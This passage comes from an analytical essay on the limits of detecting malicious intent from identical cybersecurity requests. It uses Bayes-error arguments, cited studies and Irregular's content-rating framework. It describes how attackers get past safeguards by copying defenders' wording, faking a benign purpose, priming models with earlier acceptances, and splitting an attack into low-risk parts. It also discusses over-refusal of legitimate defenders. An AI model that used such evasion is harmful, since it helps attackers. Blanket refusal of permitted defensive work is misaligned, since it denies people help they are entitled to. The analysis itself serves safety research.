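x includes everything in the model's context, such as the operator's instructions, the earlier conversation and any files the user supplies. The weights are the same for every user, so a user's plans can affect the activations only by changing x. If a maintainer and an intruder send the same x, the model computes the same h for both, and every score that a probe, a sparse feature or a refusal direction derives from h is also the same.

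In practice, two runs on the same text can differ a little. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models still vary when the user sets them to always pick the most probable token. Rounding is part of the reason, because it can make a sum depend on the order of addition. On a computer that kept only three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would come to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would come to 101. Gond, Kamath and colleagues' *LLM-42* traces the variation to servers that process several requests together, because the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

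None of this variation depends on why someone sent the request. If an operator ran the maintainer's and the intruder's requests a thousand times each under the same conditions, both would produce the same spread of activations. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) also observe that a difference in hidden intent can't be detected from identical text alone, though they add that a safe and useful answer may still be possible.

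### The lowest possible error rate

Suppose that a share p of the people who send a given text are malicious, and that a detector flags this text with probability q. It can't use a higher q for the malicious senders, because it receives the same input from everyone. It makes a mistake when it flags a harmless sender or lets a malicious one through, so its error rate on this text is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = p + q(1 − 2p)

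If p is less than one half, the error rate is lowest at q = 0, where it equals p. If p is more than one half, it is lowest at q = 1, where it equals 1 − p. Therefore

error rate ≥ min(p, 1 − p)

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any method could achieve. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) explains that, for a problem with two classes, it equals the probability of the less likely class, averaged over all inputs. If a fifth of all security requests had p = 0.05 and the rest revealed the sender's purpose with certainty, the Bayes error would be 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%. If a probe scored clearly better than this, its developers would have reason to suspect the test, because the examples might contain a shortcut, like the differences between datasets that Fomin found in activations.

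For a single text, suppose 1,000 people send the same request for an exploit, 950 of them defenders and 50 attackers. An operator that has only the text can choose among responses like these (the random refusals show averages):

| Response | Defenders helped | Attackers helped | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every request | 950 | 50 | 50 (5%) |
| Refuse a tenth at random | 855 | 45 | 140 (14%) |
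| Refuse half at random | 475 | 25 | 500 (50%) |
| Block every request | 0 | 0 | 950 (95%) |

Allowing every request gives the lowest possible error rate, 5%, but helps all 50 attackers. Blocking every request stops the attackers but also turns away all 950 defenders. Refusing at random rejects both groups at the same rate, so it turns away 19 defenders for each attacker. A detector that uses only this text has a detection rate equal to its false positive rate at every setting, so its AUROC is 0.5.

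As with Anthropic's safety margin, the best choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. Here the operator should block the request if helping one attacker does more damage than refusing 19 defenders, and a better probe wouldn't change that.

The operator can also give everyone a partial answer. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied such answers in *OpenSafeIntent*, using 115 sets of prompts in seven areas of harm, including computer security. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. Models' answers to dual-use prompts were often unsafe even when they stayed general and left out the procedure. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and dealt with that task concretely were unsafe much less often.

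A model might answer the thousand requests above by explaining how to check whether a system still has the flaw and how to fix it. Many of the 950 defenders could use that explanation, and the 50 attackers could use little of it directly. But a penetration tester who has to demonstrate a break-in would still lack the exploit.

### Differences in context

People who type the same final sentence may have supplied different code, named different targets or had different conversations beforehand. In those cases x differs, so the activations can differ, and a probe may be able to distinguish the requests.

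Suppose 600 of the thousand people attach the program's source code, and 590 of them are defenders and 10 are attackers. The other 400, of whom 360 are defenders and 40 are attackers, give only the address of a running system. The lowest possible number of mistakes is still 50, because attackers are a minority in both groups. But the information helps an operator that worries more about attackers than about refusals. Blocking only the second group stops 40 of the 50 attackers and turns away nine defenders for each attacker stopped, compared with 19 if the operator blocked everyone. Anthropic uses a similar clue when it applies different rules to source code and compiled programs.

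Context can also change what a model does without revealing anything about the user. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 50 ambiguous security requests, either alone or after an invented conversation in which the assistant had twice accepted or twice refused the same request. The models complied fully in 75.3% of cases with no earlier conversation, 81.0% after acceptances and 57.8% after refusals.

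The researchers wrote the histories, so the differences did not depend on who was asking. Even an acceptance on an unrelated subject had a large effect. In a smaller test with 20 requests, models complied in 67 of 160 cases after refusals, 108 after unrelated acceptances and 123 after related ones. A probe trained on conversations like these could learn to detect an earlier refusal without getting any better at detecting an attacker.

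An operator could also add a user's verified status to the context. The activations for a verified tester and an anonymous user would then differ, but the difference would come from information the operator already had.

### Activity and stated purpose

The bound concerns labels that the text leaves uncertain. Whether a request asks for a working exploit normally depends only on the text, so the label is the same whoever sends it. If the label is "exploit", then p = 1 and the lowest possible error rate is min(1, 0) = 0. A probe could in principle correctly identify the activity in all 1,000 requests in the example.

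The same reasoning applies to requests that state different purposes. They are different texts, and Schwarz and others' results on paired prompts suggest that probes can learn to separate some of them. The bound therefore gives no reason to doubt those results. It only limits what we can infer from them about users' actual intent.

A user may lie about the purpose, and Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that adversaries can easily fabricate any context that a safety system infers from the prompt or the conversation. Suppose a probe flags 95% of requests that state a malicious purpose and 2% of those that state a defensive one. If a share s of attackers state their purpose honestly and the rest copy a defender's wording, the share of attackers that the probe catches is

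0.95s + 0.02(1 − s)

In a test where every attacker is honest (s = 1), the probe detects 95% of them. If only one attacker in ten is honest, it detects about 11%, or roughly six of the 50 attackers in the example, even though the probe itself works exactly as it did in the test.

Many test sets resemble the honest case. Four people read the *OpenSafeIntent* prompts and confirmed that the intent of every malicious version was valid, which makes the set a good test of whether models respond to a purpose they can read. But an attacker could remove the revealing words and send something close to the dual-use version. Uppaal and colleagues also found that rewording dual-use prompts slightly, while keeping their meaning and ambiguity, often changed models' behaviour. Some differences in how models treat requests are therefore due to phrasing alone.

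*When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* comes closer to the dishonest case. Its 2,200 security requests are for something harmful but don't state a harmful aim. The nine AI agents it tested varied widely in safety. A careful reader could still recognise the harmful content in these requests, so they are easier to classify than identical requests from attackers and defenders. A detector that does well on them has recognised what the answer would do, which is harder for an attacker to hide than a motive.

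Some attackers don't lie about their purpose, and a probe for stated purpose can still detect them. Its measured detection rate is best understood as the rate for people who write like the attackers in the test.

### How often real requests are ambiguous

Exact duplicates are probably uncommon among long security requests, because each contains its own code, file names and error messages. The argument proves a limit only for identical text, so if attackers and defenders usually write differently, a detector could use the difference until attackers changed their habits. Attackers can also copy a defender's wording. One of the requests that Yang and colleagues used came from a public forum, so anyone could paste it into a chatbot. The poster wanted to test the limit on login attempts at a website they described as their own, but the researchers' experts classified the request as high-risk.

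The best available evidence on real requests comes from *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to search WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The models picked out 14,727 English prompts about security or privacy from about 1.7 million, a little under 1%. In a check against human labels, they missed about a quarter of the security prompts, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

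The researchers then read 450 of these prompts, 50 from each of nine categories. They classed 53 (11.8%) as defensive, including requests to assess an app's safety or set up a protective tool, and 31 (6.9%) as harmful or offensive, such as requests to bypass a computer's access controls. A third were only requests for general knowledge.

These percentages count every category equally, because each contributed 50 prompts regardless of its size. Weighting the categories by size gives roughly 14% defensive and 6% harmful. The mix also varied greatly between categories. In the hacking and malware category, 11 of the 50 prompts were harmful and three were defensive. In the two categories for protecting networks, applications and data, 18 of the 100 prompts were defensive and none were harmful.

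The study doesn't count dual-use requests, and adding its defensive and harmful prompts together wouldn't give that count, because some of them are unambiguous. Someone who asks whether a shopping app is safe is plainly not preparing an attack, while a general question about how an attack works could help either an attacker or a defender. If, say, a fifth of the security prompts were dual-use, they would make up about 0.2% of all the prompts searched. Ambiguous requests could therefore be rare in a chatbot's traffic but still be a large part of a penetration tester's work.

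The study probably captures little of that professional work. It excluded prompts longer than 7,000 characters, many of which contained pasted code, and conversations that the collection's filters had marked as toxic. Its sample represents the requests of ordinary chatbot users better than those of security teams or serious attackers.

Kim and colleagues describe borderline cases in which attackers' and defenders' questions look alike. In one, the sender addresses the model as a security consultant and asks for a long list of browser exploits "so we can review and fix them". In another, the sender asks for help with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, "for educational purposes". Kim and colleagues discuss both among the harmful requests, but either sender may have been telling the truth. The researchers had only the text, so their labels can't establish p, the share of such senders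 who are malicious. Estimating p would take other evidence, such as investigations of what people did with the answers.

### Irregular's alternative

If text can't reliably reveal who is malicious, an operator can instead ask what would follow from answering everyone who sends it. Linder and colleagues' paper, most of whose authors work at the security company Irregular, builds a framework on this idea. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the paper, describes the change as replacing the question of whether a request is offensive with a comparison of its offensive and defensive value. Experts rate each request in five ways:

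| Rating | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None to nearly all |
| Offensive risk | How much harm that attack could do | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer demonstrates | A novice's to that of an expert with ten years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible to essential |
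| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such requests | Almost never to routinely |

A model that checks a private program for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and one that searches the program for common security flaws contributes a little. If the user also asks for exploits for those flaws, the model contributes meaningfully. If it is then asked to find vulnerable systems and attack them, it contributes nearly everything.

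The ratings combine into an offensive value and a defensive value. The offensive value of an answer is roughly how much it raises an attack's chance of success, multiplied by the harm the attack would do. Contribution and complexity together indicate how much the chance rises, since an answer that any novice could find elsewhere adds little. Defensive value depends on the benefit of each answer and on how many legitimate users want one.

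A simplified calculation shows how this could settle the case of the thousand identical requests. Let b be the benefit to each defender, d the increase in each attacker's chance of success and H the harm of a successful attack. The operator should allow the request if

950b > 50dH

With b = 1 and H = 100, this holds when d is below 0.19, so the operator should allow a request that raises an attacker's chances by five percentage points and block one that raises them by 50. The operator treats all 1,000 people alike and doesn't try to identify the 50 attackers. Linder and colleagues let each organisation decide how to weigh the ratings, and their example policies use decision trees instead of a single sum.

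Judging requests by their content can still separate ones that look alike. The paper compares a request to make a program start automatically on a Cisco network device with a similar request for Windows. Standard lists of attack techniques put both in the same class, but the experts rated the Windows version as less risky, less complex and more common among legitimate users, because administrators often need to do this on Windows.

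The ratings describe the request, so in principle a probe could learn to predict them without running into the limit on detecting actual intent. Linder and colleagues used expert raters and left automatic rating to others. The experts mostly agreed on offensive contribution, which resembles Saebo and colleagues' weaponisation score, but they based their ratings of legitimate frequency largely on their own careers. The paper recommends measuring frequency from data.

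How often legitimate users send a request also isn't enough to determine p. If they send it 1,000 times a month, p is about 1% when attackers send it ten times and 50% when attackers send it 1,000 times. The paper suggests also rating how often illegitimate users send the request, since the ratio between the two frequencies may matter more.

Ignoring the stated purpose also has a drawback, because a policy based only on the five ratings would disregard an openly stated plan to rob a company. An operator could avoid this by giving no credit for claims of innocence but still refusing people who announce a crime, since users have a motive to fake innocence and very little motive to fake criminal intent.

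### Blocked defenders and divided work

A content-based policy still refuses some defenders' requests. The strictest example in the paper allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse a request to review a domain name server's settings and suggest stronger protection, because the request's offensive risk is rated medium. Yet the experts rated the request as contributing almost nothing to an attack and having significant defensive benefit. Linder and colleagues write that the policy would certainly block many legitimate requests, and they present it only to show what the framework can express.

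More permissive policies would allow the server review, but they can't allow every authorised tester's request without also allowing the same request from intruders. The paper therefore suggests combining the framework with verified access.

A written policy also has to affect what models do. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) sets out its own criteria for refusing offensive work and tests eight leading models on attacks against web applications. Six hardly ever refused, even where the criteria called for a refusal.

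Rating each request separately also lets an attacker split an operation into parts that each contribute little. Linder and colleagues argue that in campaigns like GTG-1002, an AI-orchestrated espionage operation that Anthropic reported in 2025, requests that individually receive low ratings can together supply the decisive parts of an attack. They therefore consider checks on single requests necessary but insufficient, and recommend controls that consider a user's history.

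Probes have the same weakness when the parts of an operation are spread across separate conversations, because no single set of activations reflects the whole. Within one conversation, later activations can reflect everything that came before. Yang and colleagues tested dialogues that stated a task openly and then worked through it in stages, from an explanation to a limited proof of concept. Full compliance fell from 74.2% for direct requests to 57.2% at the end of these dialogues. Among the answers that changed from compliance to refusal, 54% mentioned the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that stayed compliant. The models may have been reacting to the accumulated work, but compliance with clearly benign tasks also fell, from 199 of 200 cases to 180.
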